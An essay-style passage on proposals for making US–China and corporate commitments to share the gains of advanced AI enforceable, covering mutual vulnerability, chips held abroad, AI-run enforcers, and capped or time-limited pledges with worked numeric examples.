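Under the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a recommended plan for delaying superintelligence until 2040, the United States and China would each be able to destroy the other's computing capacity. A critical response, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, argues that the plan gives them no less drastic procedure for settling disputes. One of the plan's authors replied that even a loosely structured deal would improve on the present situation. Friedman adds in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*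 that deliberately vulnerable data centres might invite a first strike, or be destroyed after a false alarm. Nuclear deterrence is more stable because enough weapons can survive an attack to retaliate.

Patell and Guest consider a milder hostage, in which a country places valuable assets with a third party and loses them if it breaks its word. They like the idea of keeping AI chips abroad, since the owner could still use them remotely while the host could seize or destroy them. But a winner might find the loss trivial, or take the chips back by force. The first problem might be manageable if the deposit grew with the country's economy.

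AI might make promises more binding. Each country could put AI systems in charge of punishing breaches, including its own, though the other country would have to verify that those systems would do what their owner said. Alternatively, the two could build a joint force run by AI to enforce the agreement. Forethought notes that capturing any enforcer strong enough to be credible has always been "the highest-stakes game in town", but it hopes that a jointly designed AI could be harder to corrupt than a human army. Forethought is unsure whether such a deal is possible but more hopeful than not.

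Some proposals avoid the need for a later transfer. A commentary from LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, describes a joint American and Chinese laboratory that would build one base model and adapt it for each country. The two countries would also split the computing power for running it roughly equally. Neither would then have to trust the other to hand anything over after winning. Michael Dickens raises an objection to plans like this in the comments on Forethought and finm's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), a summary of the same paper. If the two countries could cooperate so closely, he would rather they agreed not to build superintelligence until people knew how to make it safe.

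An easier way for companies to remove the temptation is to transfer shares to an independent body now, while the shares are worth less and courts can still protect the new owner. Anthropic's fund is not yet such a body, because Anthropic owns it.

### Promising before knowing enough

An enforceable pledge has its own drawback, because the people who write it know less than the people who will live under it. Forethought cites Russia, which gave its citizens vouchers for shares of national wealth in the 1990s. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and didn't understand what the vouchers could be worth, so they sold them almost at once for trivial sums. A small group of insiders ended up with much of the wealth.

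Governments could make a similar mistake with AI. A poor country might accept a fixed annual payment that looked generous in 2027 but turned out to be a tiny fraction of what the leader gained. Two powers might divide the world's future resources between themselves and leave everyone else out. They might also lock in moral views they would later regret.

A winner who gives later can see what people need. Nobody planning aid for Europe in 1940 could have known that a shortage of dollars would be the main obstacle to its recovery seven years later. A pledge made today to pay for retraining might likewise be useless if AI could do every job people retrained for.

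Forethought proposes safeguards such as limiting a deal to 20 years, letting a trusted arbiter cancel terms that were plainly foolish when signed, or capping how much of their future resources parties could commit. Short deals have a serious drawback, because whoever is stronger at renewal will dictate the new terms, and both sides may race to be that party. A capped deal can still keep most of the benefit of sharing. In the logarithmic example, guaranteeing the loser 10% is worth 3,000 units to each country, well over half the value of an even split.

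Owen Cotton-Barratt, replying to Forethought and finm, suggests fixing only the general principles of a deal and trusting wiser people in the future to interpret them fairly. But if the winner interprets them, vague principles may be worth little more than its goodwill, and rivals may again fear that it will spend the money on its own causes. A safer pledge would set the amount and name an independent body to decide how to spend it.

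### Whether hope of generosity weakens a pledge

People who expect the winner to share have less reason to demand a promise. In Forethought's example, an agreement to split evenly multiplies each country's prospects by fifty if the winner would otherwise keep everything. If both countries are sure the winner would give 5% anyway, the same agreement only slightly more than doubles them.

That confidence also makes terms harder to agree on. When the countries have even odds of winning, it raises the smallest guaranteed share each would accept from 1% to about 22%. The effect is stronger when one country is ahead. A country with a 90% chance of winning would accept an even split if losing meant ruin, but would demand about 71% if it trusted its rival to give it 5%. So a leader that trusts its rival to be kind has a reason to refuse a pledge.

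Once a pledge exists, however, later motives make it more dependable. Suppose that a 5% pledge has a 60% chance of being enforceable, and that a winner who could escape it would still pay half the time. The loser then has an 80% chance of getting the money. Before the race, that is worth about 1,180 units to each country, compared with about 640 for the pledge alone and 470 for generosity alone. These figures assume that the winner's willingness to pay doesn't depend on whether the pledge is enforceable. In practice, the same jump in power could leave courts unable to enforce the pledge and remove the winner's fear, so both protections would fail together.

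A pledge can in turn strengthen later motives. It gives voters, employees and foreign governments a specific sum to demand, and a breach to point to if it goes unpaid. It also spares a company's directors from justifying a new gift to shareholders. Legal commitments can give officials a reason to step in, as OpenAI's charitable status did for two attorneys general.

The danger is greatest before anyone signs a pledge, when statements of good intentions can replace a commitment. Leaders who say they will share could reduce it by binding themselves to give a modest part of what they expect to give. A founder who sincerely plans to give away 80% loses little by making the first 10% irrevocable. Refusing would not prove bad faith, since the founder might worry about investors or about choosing the wrong recipients. But an independent trust with broad purposes would address the worry about recipients,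 and the founder could fund it with personal shares without taking anything from the company's other investors.
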